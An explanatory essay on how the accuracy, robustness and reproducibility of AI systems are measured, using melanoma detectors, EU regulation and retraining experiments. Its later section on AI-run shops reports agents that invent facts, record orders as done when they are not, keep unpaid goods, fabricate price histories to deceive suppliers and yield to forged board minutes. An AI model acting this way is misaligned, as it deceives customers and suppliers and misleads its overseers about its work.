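A program that looks for melanoma is right when it flags a melanoma (a true positive, TP) or clears a harmless mole (a true negative, TN). It is wrong when it flags a harmless mole (a false positive, FP) or misses a melanoma (a false negative, FN). All the common metrics are ratios based on the counts of these four outcomes.

Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 moles, 20 of which are melanomas, and runs two programs on the photos. The first always answers "no melanoma", so it clears all 9,980 harmless moles and misses all 20 melanomas. The second is a real detector. It finds 18 of the 20 melanomas, raises false alarms on 499 harmless moles and clears the other 9,481.

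| Metric | Formula | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | (TP + TN) / all moles | 99.8% | 94.99% |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 3.5% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 92.5% |

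The useless program, which always answers "no", scores almost five percentage points higher on classification accuracy because nearly all the moles in the test are harmless and it gets all of those right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the 20 melanomas as much total weight as the 9,980 harmless moles, and the useless program then does no better than a coin toss.

The detector's precision of 3.5% looks very poor beside its other scores. Only 18 of the 517 moles it flags are melanomas. This is mostly because melanomas are so rare that even a small error rate among the 9,980 harmless moles produces far more false alarms than there are melanomas.

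The negative predictive value also depends on how rare the disease is. The program that always answers "no" reaches 99.8% on this metric too, so the company's figure would mean nothing if DERM screened the general population. The figure means more in the clinics that use DERM. NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and tests, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. Always answering "no" there would give a negative predictive value of only 94%.

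The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. *AI Comedy of Errors*, a blog post that starts from the Guidelines' definition of accuracy, describes a hypothetical hate-speech filter with 99% classification accuracy on a platform with a million comments a day, 1% of them hateful. The filter catches 98% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it flags 9,800 hateful comments and 9,900 innocent ones, so if the platform deleted everything flagged, about half the deleted comments would be innocent.

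### The price of a missed cancer

Selecting metrics is the first of four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify in any test of performance. They call them "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that also involves a judgement about which harms are acceptable. A false alarm means an extra appointment, some anxious days and perhaps a biopsy (a tissue sample for the laboratory), while a missed melanoma can mean that a patient dies of a cancer that doctors could have treated.

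The paper describes how a metric can reflect this difference by multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor U. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and U for a missed melanoma, the program that always answers "no" has a total penalty of 20U, and the detector has a total penalty of 2U + 499. The detector is better when 18U is greater than 499, or when U is above about 27.7.

Most people would probably accept 28 unnecessary check-ups to find one melanoma, which makes the detector the better program. But 28 might seem too many if every flagged patient had surgery, or if the extra appointments delayed treatment for people with other diseases. The comparison also depends on how common melanoma is. If 200 of the 10,000 moles were melanomas and the detector had the same recall and specificity, it would be the better program as soon as U exceeded 2.7.

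Someone has to choose U. Anyone who ranks the two programs by classification accuracy has set U at 1, even if they never considered the question, because accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as one mistake each.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using any value of U means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some ethicists dispute that this can be done. The objection is serious, but a hospital with too few dermatologists already makes this trade when it decides which patients to see first. Stating a value for U at least lets others challenge it. A better reason for caution is that a single U treats all missed melanomas as equally harmful, although a slow-growing one that a doctor finds at the next visit does much less harm than one that has spread.

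### Combining the figures

The second choice is how to balance several metrics. A common way to combine precision and recall is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 score is 6.7% and its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, though both are standard summaries of the same 10,000 answers. The F1 score is so low because it is pulled towards the weaker of its two components and ignores the 9,481 harmless moles that the detector cleared. A company would prefer to advertise the balanced accuracy, while a rival might quote the F1 score.

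A more general version, the F-score, has a parameter β for giving recall more weight. With β at 2, the detector's score rises from 6.7% to about 15%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that because the effect of β is not linear, even a developer who knows how much more recall should count will struggle to choose the right value, and an inspector will find it even harder to work out the developer's priorities afterwards. A weighted sum would be easier to interpret.

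The paper favours reporting the metrics separately, which seems right for a medical product. A dermatologist who knows that the detector has a recall of 90% and a precision of 3.5% can plan for both missed melanomas and false alarms. Annex IV of the AI Act does not expressly require providers to separate the metrics. Even with separate reporting, somebody still has to make a value judgement about how low each figure may be.

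### Which moles are in the test

The third choice is which data developers use to measure performance. Two studies of DERM show how much the sample matters. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 skin lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England, over three months from November 2024. For 353 lesions, they compared DERM's and the dermatologists' diagnoses with biopsy results.

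DERM had a recall of 95.3% for skin cancers, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists. Its specificity was only 21%, compared with their 61%, and its precision was 46.5%, compared with their 62.1%. The recall figures somewhat overstate DERM's advantage, because the dermatologists were worried enough to order a biopsy for the cancers they "missed", though they had listed another diagnosis first.

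DERM's negative predictive value in this study was 85%, far below the advertised 99.8%. Much of the gap comes from the sample, which lacked obviously harmless moles because doctors biopsy lesions that worry them. The published figures imply that about 42% of the 353 lesions were cancers and that DERM's classification accuracy was about 52%. A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 58%, so the problem with classification accuracy extends beyond very rare diseases.

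*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, used a much larger sample of 90,236 lesions with a known outcome, from patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. All the authors are affiliated with Skin Analytics. The paper reports a negative predictive value of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. The tool correctly cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign without a biopsy, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that had one. The second figure is close to the 21% in the hospital study, so the company's results for difficult cases are similar to the independent ones.

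The company's higher figures rest partly on a different standard for deciding whether a lesion was cancerous. When a lesion was not biopsied, McLauchlan and colleagues relied on a dermatologist's diagnosis that it was benign. If the tool and the dermatologist both mistook a cancer for a harmless mole, the tool's answer would count as correct. Doctors cannot reasonably biopsy every harmless-looking mole, so any large study will have some of this uncertainty.

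Performance also depends on the camera. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* describes an algorithm whose specificity, at 95% recall, was 78.1% with photographs from one smartphone, 75.6% with another and 45.5% with professional cameras. Who takes the picture may matter even more. According to *From ABCD to AI*, apps with a claimed recall of 95% on existing images often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them, because phone pictures taken at home are less sharp and less well lit than those in medical image collections.

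Test data must also represent the patients the detector will be used on. Suppose a test contains 190 melanomas from patients with light skin, of which a detector finds 181, and 10 from patients with dark skin, of which it finds 5. Its overall recall is 93%, but it misses half the melanomas in patients with dark skin. NICE found that one of the main DERM studies had no participants with black skin and another had 1%. Recent company data on brown and black skin showed no missed cancers, but there was little of it, so NICE requires a health professional to review DERM's results for these patients.

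Developers usually try to avoid such gaps with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set may have the right shares of women and of black patients but still contain almost no black women. Developers have to decide which characteristics matter most, and people in the groups left out bear the risk if the decision is wrong.

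Melanoma's rarity makes the problem worse because it leaves recall, the most important figure, the least certain. The detector in the worked example found 18 of 20 melanomas, so by a standard calculation its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Its classification accuracy is based on 10,000 moles and is precise to within half a percentage point, which may give a buyer false confidence.

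### How good is good enough

The last of the four choices is the threshold for accepting a system. An obvious rule is that it should do at least as well as a human doctor, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether this means an average doctor or the best one. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that followed patients in clinics. Dermatologists' recall for melanoma ranged from 41.8% to 96.6% and averaged 78.6%. A company that may choose its own human comparison can therefore make the threshold easy or very hard to meet.

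The right threshold also depends on what the system is used for. The paper describes a hypothetical hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a dermatologist only if a general practitioner finds something suspicious. Software that replaces the yearly examination should perform better than the dermatologists, but software that adds a check for the general population could be useful with a lower score, because those patients would otherwise have only the general practitioner's opinion.

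Earnshaw and colleagues provide evidence on how assisting doctors differs from replacing them. With DERM in use, 22% of the lesions needed no face-to-face appointment, which helps a department short of staff. But dermatologists who checked the images remotely found four cancers among lesions that DERM had called benign. None was a melanoma, but the patients would have gone home undiagnosed if DERM had worked alone. Whether the saved appointments justify such misses again depends on U.

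Regulators can set a numerical threshold if the product's use is narrow enough. The US Food and Drug Administration did so for software that helps trained doctors assess skin lesions. Its *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) requires the software to have recall above 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer can clinically justify an alternative. This supports Bisconti and Galisai's argument that numerical thresholds belong in rules for individual sectors.

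A minimum recall is not enough, however, because a program that flags every mole has a recall of 100%. The FDA's advisory panel had said that thresholds should also account for false alarms, including their psychological effects. DermaSensor, a device for general practitioners that the FDA authorised in 2024, flagged most of the harmless lesions in its main trial. According to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, it had a recall of 95.5% but a specificity of only 20.7% to 32.5%.

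Developers can often trade one kind of error for the other without changing the model. Many systems give each mole a score and raise an alarm if it reaches a cut-off chosen by the developer. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* summarises a study called PROVE-AI, in which researchers fixed the cut-off in advance, aiming for 95% recall. On 603 lesions, including 95 melanomas, the algorithm achieved 96.8% recall and 37.4% specificity. A higher cut-off would have spared some patients a false alarm but probably missed more melanomas.

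### Calibration

The Guidelines ask that systems indicate likely errors. PANELFIT, an online guide to research ethics and data protection, similarly recommends that each result come with a measure of the system's confidence, partly to show when a person may need to step in. This measure helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities the system gives closely match how often the predicted events happen.

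Suppose a system gives 100 moles a 10% chance of being melanoma and another 100 a 60% chance, and 10 moles in the first group and 60 in the second turn out to be melanomas. The system is well calibrated because its predicted chances match the actual rates. A second system sorts the moles into the same two groups but gives them chances of 1% and 99%. If both systems flag every mole above 50%, they miss the same 10 melanomas and raise the same 40 false alarms, so they have the same classification accuracy (75%), recall and precision. But a doctor who trusts the second system would send the first 100 patients home expecting one melanoma among them, when there are ten.

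Calibration cannot replace the other metrics. In the clinic with 10,000 moles, a system that gave every mole a 0.2% chance of being melanoma would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help separate dangerous moles from harmless ones. A useful system has to do that as well as give calibrated probabilities.

With calibrated probabilities, a hospital can apply its own value of U. If a mole has a probability p of being melanoma, clearing it has an expected harm of p × U and flagging it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Flagging is better when p exceeds 1 / (1 + U). A hospital that sets U at 19 should flag every mole with more than a 5% chance of melanoma, and one that sets U at 99 should flag those above 1%.

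This helps to explain an odd result in the hospital study. Among 318 biopsied lesions that no dermatologist had reviewed beforehand, DERM gave the precise diagnosis in 28.6% of cases, against 61.6% for the dermatologists. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that DERM might label a lesion "melanoma" even when the estimated chance of melanoma is only 5%, to avoid missing a cancer. This fits NICE's description of the tool, in which DERM reports the more severe type when a lesion has features of more than one.

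Flagging such a lesion may be sensible, but a doctor who sees only the word "melanoma" learns nothing about the other 95%. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that wrong labels will influence doctors' own assessments, and propose the broader labels "malignant", "premalignant" and "benign". These would put fewer wrong diagnoses on the screen. A calibrated probability would come closer to what the Guidelines ask for, because the doctor could see which warnings are probably false.

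### Is the Guidelines' definition at fault?

It would be unfair to blame the Guidelines for misleading figures like the 99.8% accuracy of the program that always answers "no". They never prescribe classification accuracy, and their phrase "correct judgements" is compatible with any metric in the table. The expert group also asked for more accuracy where lives are at stake, and in its pilot list it asked developers which definition of accuracy they needed. A developer who followed the whole document would not release a detector that finds no melanomas.

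However, the definition itself does not mention that there is a choice to make. Read literally, it favours the wrong program, which makes 9,980 correct judgements to the detector's 9,499. Readers have to take the difference between the two kinds of mistake from elsewhere in the text, such as the principle of prevention of harm. A definition that covers spam filters and weather forecasts cannot list metrics for each use, but it could ask the developers of any system to state which errors matter most and who decided this.

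According to Earnshaw and colleagues, each NHS hospital trust can have DERM adjusted to its own risk preference. Two patients with identical moles could therefore receive different results in neighbouring towns, and neither would learn from an accuracy figure that the hospitals had made different choices.

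## Neural networks tested again and again: what robustness and reproducibility measure

The accuracy figures for a melanoma detector describe one trained program. If the company trained it again with the same code and photographs, the figures would probably differ slightly. Such detectors are usually neural networks, models made up of many adjustable numbers called weights. Training typically starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so the figures depend partly on chance.

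### The same network, trained 100 times

In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) measured how much this luck matters. They ran 186 experiments and trained the same network 100 times in each, for a total of 18,600 training runs. In 28 experiments the networks classified images, and in the other 158 they forecast measurements such as road traffic, weather or the temperature of electricity transformers. The image networks were ResNets and Vision Transformers, two widely used designs, in several sizes. The four forecasting models, Autoformer, iTransformer, TSMixer and NLinear, ranged from about 10,000 weights to nearly 15 million.

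Within an experiment, only the random seed changed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Here it determined the initial weights and the order of the training data. Coakley and Gundersen call this implementation-level randomness, but they kept the hardware and software fixed, so their results leave out any variation from a different chip or software library. They cite work by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%. A detector's overall accuracy could therefore change little while its accuracy on melanomas varies widely.

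The table gives the results for three ResNets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Network | Mean classification accuracy over 100 runs | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 91.19% | 1.18 points |
| ResNet56 | 92.05% | 3.19 points |
| ResNet110 | 93.56% | 1.03 points |

On average, ResNet56 was 0.86 percentage points more accurate than ResNet20, but its results varied almost three times as much. Anyone who trained each network only once could have wrongly concluded that ResNet20 was more accurate. ResNet110 had both the highest mean and the smallest spread, so developers do not always have to give up stability to gain accuracy.

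Across all the image experiments, Coakley and Gundersen found no statistically significant link between a network's average performance and its spread. In forecasting, they found a moderate link, with better models varying less. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems because it pools datasets that differ greatly in difficulty and size. One has only about 420 test images, so a single image moves the score by about a quarter of a percentage point. The three ResNets are a fairer comparison because they were all tested on the same photographs. Among them, a higher mean sometimes came with larger variability.

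The forecasting models had more bad outliers, meaning runs with errors far above those of the middle half, than the image networks did. They averaged 2.8 per 100 runs, compared with one for the image networks. On one set of electrical transformer temperatures, NLinear had a slightly lower average error than iTransformer (0.428 against 0.433), but the gap between its best and worst runs was almost nine times as wide, and 11 of its 100 runs were bad outliers. Most studies train a model only three to ten times. At a rate of 2.8 in 100, even a set of ten runs would contain no bad outlier about three-quarters of the time.

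The length of training also affects both average performance and its spread. After ten passes through the training data, ResNet20 had a mean of 75.94% and a spread of 11 points, and both figures improved greatly by the end of training. Autoformer's average error instead rose over ten passes, and the spread of its errors tripled. For each forecasting model, the point in training with the lowest average error also had the smallest spread or close to it, so developers who stop there to minimize error also get most of the available stability.

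Coakley and Gundersen warn that bad outliers are unacceptable in medicine, finance and other high-stakes fields. But a hospital buys only one trained network, and the manufacturer can test the networks it trains and discard the bad ones. Variation between runs is a bigger problem when a manufacturer retrains a product for an update without repeating all the tests, or when researchers claim that one method is better than another after a single run of each. If a developer trains 100 networks and advertises the best score, that score is partly luck, and the same network may do less well on new images.

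The study also shows a gap in the Guidelines' definition of reproducibility as the same behaviour under the same conditions, which does not specify whether the random seed is one of those conditions. Coakley and Gundersen set up their software so that the same seed would give the same result. If the seed counts as a condition, their experiments are reproducible, and a developer can meet the definition by recording the seed. If it does not count, hardly any neural network is exactly reproducible. Coakley and Gundersen suggest that researchers should try to reproduce the whole distribution of results instead of a single figure. This test is more useful, but it takes much more computation because it requires many training runs.

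### Robustness of what, and to what

Coakley and Gundersen call a network robust if its performance hardly changes with the random seed. Other researchers use the word for networks that still perform well on blurred pictures, under deliberate attack or on patients from another country. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) says that a technical report already adopted as a European standard describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system can do that. An image classifier, for example, cannot identify what is in front of a camera whose lens cap is on.

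Tamponi and colleagues propose that a claim of robustness should specify what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). Developers measure performance under normal conditions, introduce the change and measure again. They then compare the drop in performance with a tolerance, the largest drop they are willing to accept. The tolerance should be smaller where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. The idea of a tolerance comes partly from the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote.

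Suppose that model A correctly classifies 95% of clean images and 70% of noisy ones, while model B correctly classifies 90% and 86%. If a model counts as robust when noise lowers its accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, only B is robust, because it loses 4 points and A loses 25, even though A is more accurate on clean images.

A buyer's choice of model should depend on how common noisy images are. If their share is q, A's overall accuracy is 95 − 25q percent and B's is 90 − 4q percent. The two are equal when q is 5/21, or about 24%. A clinic where one photograph in ten is noisy would get fewer mistakes from A, the model that failed the robustness test. It might still choose B if the noisy photographs come mostly from one group of patients, because that group would bear nearly all of A's extra errors.

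Whether a system counts as robust can also depend on the metric. The detector in the earlier example found 18 of the 20 melanomas among 10,000 moles. Suppose blurred photographs reduce this to 10 and change nothing else. Its recall falls from 90% to 50%, but its classification accuracy falls only from 94.99% to 94.91%. If the tolerance is a drop of 5 percentage points, the manufacturer could truthfully report that classification accuracy is robust to blur, even though the detector now misses half the melanomas.

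Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical imaging systems to show how much the answer to "robustness to what?" can vary. One system detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and its researchers tested it with six kinds of attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to force a wrong answer. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to see whether it would work for a different population. Both teams measured how well their system separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change, but a system could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

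The comparison is good evidence that a claim of robustness is close to meaningless unless it specifies the test, but weaker evidence that each use needs its own test. The kidney system was also trained on one collection of images and tested on another, from Aachen, so it too had to work with images from new hospitals. A tuberculosis system could also be attacked. The tests may differ as much because of the researchers' interests as because of what each clinic needs.

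Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to define the principles and terms, and standards for each field to list the disturbances that matter there. A shared, regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks would help providers choose suitable methods. Bisconti and Galisai made a similar argument about accuracy. Lists of disturbances would help a small company that does not know which ones to test. They would not determine the tolerance, because that depends on how much harm people will accept.

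### Right every time

A model's answers can vary even when nobody retrains it. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for this inconsistency, using 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

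The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change, for example, the names, the order of clauses or the layout. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original. Every model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

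The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Requiring consistency also turned small differences between models into large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when consistency was required.

Small error rates add up over repeated tries. If a model is right 97% of the time and its tries are independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. This matches the exam result only by coincidence, because the exam required 16 correct answers, and 0.97¹⁶ is about 61%. The models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions, so their tries were not independent.

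Astra, the clearest case, was right on 97.8% of single tries and gave four correct answers in a row to 97.5% of questions. If its mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91%, so nearly all of them were repeated. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A user can often catch an occasional mistake by asking again and comparing the answers, but when the model is wrong every time, asking again doesn't help and may make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

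Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning made models more consistent, but mostly on text. When the researchers cut the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent score on mathematical and rule-based tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks fell by about three points.

These figures do not describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. This makes the exam harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. The selection probably did little to favour particular models, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The exam also does not show that people are more consistent than models. The human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they answered only those questions, once each,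 so they were not tested on giving 16 correct answers in a row.

In the Guidelines' terms, the exam's variants test reliability and its repeated tries test reproducibility. A model that scores well on a single try can still be a poor choice for work that nobody checks, such as reading thousands of meter photographs overnight.

### What the AI Act leaves unclear

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) criticise the Act for defining neither consistency nor the lifecycle in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They name random initial weights as one source of varying performance, and Coakley and Gundersen measured this kind of variation.

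Suppose a company retrains its software for screening job applications every month with a new random seed, and its classification accuracy varies between 90% and 93%. The company could call this consistent because accuracy never falls below the 90% it declared, but an applicant wrongly rejected in a month of lower accuracy might disagree. It is also unclear whether the lifecycle starts with development or with the sale. If it starts with development, an inspector might ask about the training runs the company discarded.

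Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 sets two different standards for robustness. It requires an "appropriate" level, but it also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The difference would matter to a buyer choosing between models A and B. Model A's robustness could be appropriate for a clinic with few noisy images. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" favours model B even there, although B would make more mistakes overall. A court might avoid this result by reading "possible" as "reasonably possible", but a provider cannot count on that.

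Their third concern is that the choice of accuracy metric affects how robust a system appears to be, as it did for the detector with blurred photographs. The Act requires providers to justify their metrics, so an inspector could object to a misleading choice, but Article 15 does not require providers to measure robustness with the metric that matters most to patients.

Nolte and colleagues offer their analysis as a basis for harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and the benchmarks that Article 15(2) encourages. They want the law's terms to correspond more closely to concepts in machine learning research. This is sensible because researchers already have separate measures for variation between training runs, under noise and between repeated answers. A standard could require providers to say which of these they tested. It would still leave open how much variation is acceptable in, say,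 software that ranks emergency calls, which research alone cannot determine.

### Stable and wrong

A system can be stable and still perform poorly. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is perfectly reproducible and passes any test that only limits how much performance may drop.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose model C correctly classifies 60% of clean images and 59% of noisy ones. It loses only one point, so it passes the 5-point test by a wider margin than model B. But model A, which failed the test, makes fewer mistakes than C on both kinds of image. The test therefore needs to require a minimum accuracy as well as a tolerance. Kelly and colleagues guard against this problem by counting only correct answers, so a model that repeats the same mistake 16 times scores zero for that family.

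Measures of pure consistency lack this safeguard. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use one for AI agents. They run an agent several times on each task, take the share p of runs that succeed, and calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

before averaging over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1 as well, because its outcome never changes.

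Rabanser and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure consistency separately from accuracy and report both. This is useful because consistency can make one agent more valuable than another with the same success rate. For example, two agents might each complete 90 out of 100 office tasks. If one fails at the same ten every time, the staff can do those by hand and leave the rest to the agent, but if the other fails at a different ten each time, the staff have to check all 100. Consistency cannot replace correct work, though, since an agent that always fails at all 100 tasks is as predictable as the first.

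For some tasks, people want output that varies. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, which would score high on consistency but be poorly suited to its purpose. The Guidelines can accommodate a tool with varied output, because they call for reproducibility in experiments. A developer could fix the random seed for testing and let it vary for users.

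## AI agents and tasks with no single correct answer

Running a shop, like brainstorming, can be done well in many ways. Two good shopkeepers may stock different drinks, charge different prices and disagree about discounts. Companies now give such work to AI agents. In one well-documented case, Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025.

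### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that the company set up with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic and Andon Labs told the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler.

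Claude did parts of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and it refused to explain how to make harmful substances.

Claude still lost money running the shop. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online in the US, but Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that was free to employees from the fridge next to the shop. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed out that employees were 99% of its customers, Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

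Claude also told customers, for a time, to pay into an account it had made up. It reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

### The improved version and the newsroom

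In a second phase, newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), lists the tools the company added, including software for tracking customers and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which was one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during this phase.

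A second agent acted as chief executive to make the shopkeeper stricter. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the executive agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks it was a poor supervisor because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

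In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions over three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Nearly 70 journalists tried to get free goods, according to Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the older version and persuaded it to hold a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claude cut all prices to zero. It also bought a live fish and, for "marketing purposes", a PlayStation 5, and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

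The newer version took over after a week, together with the executive agent, and at first refused price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes stating that the board had suspended the executive agent's powers and all sales for profit. The agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

Agents have improved since then. In Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts that humans could now do much better than the office machine. About 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested another of the company's agents, which rejected a forged letter on hotel paper. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they were not. The company's larger shop in San Francisco seems to be struggling. It has no customers and "nothing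 useful", according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by the news site SFGate.

### Which failures count as inaccurate

The made-up payment account, the non-existent employee and the orders wrongly noted as complete all count as failures under the Guidelines' definition of accuracy, because anyone can check them against the facts. The onion contract is also a failure if agreeing to a contract means judging it acceptable, because a statute determines whether it is.

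Pricing decisions are harder to classify. Shops sometimes sell one product at a loss to attract customers who then buy others, so selling a metal cube below cost may not be a mistake, even for an agent instructed to make a profit. A discount may win a regular customer but ruin the business if nearly everyone gets it. Claude said nothing false when it passed up a profit of about $85 on the Irn-Bru. There is no list of right answers to compare these decisions with, so calling any of them a mistake requires looking at how the whole business did.

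Counting correct decisions would also hide the size of a loss. A shop that earns $1 on each of 99 cans and loses $150 on one metal cube makes a profit on 99% of its sales but loses $51 overall.

One alternative is to measure an agent's performance by the money it makes. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a model receives $500, runs a vending machine for a year and is told that only its final bank balance matters. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported an average of $14,428 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A task with no single correct answer can therefore have a clear measure of success, provided somebody has stated the goal as a quantity.

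A bank balance is also an incomplete measure of performance. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and that Opus 5.5 made up price histories to deceive suppliers, and neither practice lowers the score. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company looks at capability and misbehaviour separately in its real shops. The simulation may also be a poor guide to real shops if a model recognises that it is in a simulation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. The model placed small orders, bargained weakly and treated failed suppliers and customer complaints as part of a test.

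### The criticism of Article 15

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) use Project Vend to introduce a wider criticism of the AI Act. They argue that Article 15 regulates performance through proxies (accuracy, consistency and robustness) and never directly requires an agent to do its task as people expect. These proxies are poorly suited to agents, though they work for image recognition, where developers can compare the output with labelled pictures.

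Accuracy is the clearest problem, because it assumes a standard by which an output is correct or incorrect, and many agents' tasks have none. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Guidelines' definition of accuracy in a footnote to this point, so the objection applies to the Guidelines as well as the Act. Their account of the newsroom trial wrongly attributes the free PlayStation and the $1,000 loss to the improved system, when both happened under the older one. The error barely weakens the argument, since the improved system also gave everything away after seeing the forged minutes.

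An AI agent that allocates limited housing assistance, for example, may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, in which case no single decision is unambiguously right.

### Three applicants and two places

Suppose a council has two places in a housing programme and has scored three applicants' need from 0 to 100. It could give the places to those in greatest need or to those who have waited longest.

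| Applicant | Need | Months waited | Greatest need | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 6 | place | no place |
| Ben | 70 | 20 | place | place |
| Carla | 40 | 36 | no place | place |

Both rules are defensible. The first helps the people who would suffer most without a place. The second follows the order in which people applied and is harder to cheat, because applicants can exaggerate their need but can't change the date on a form.

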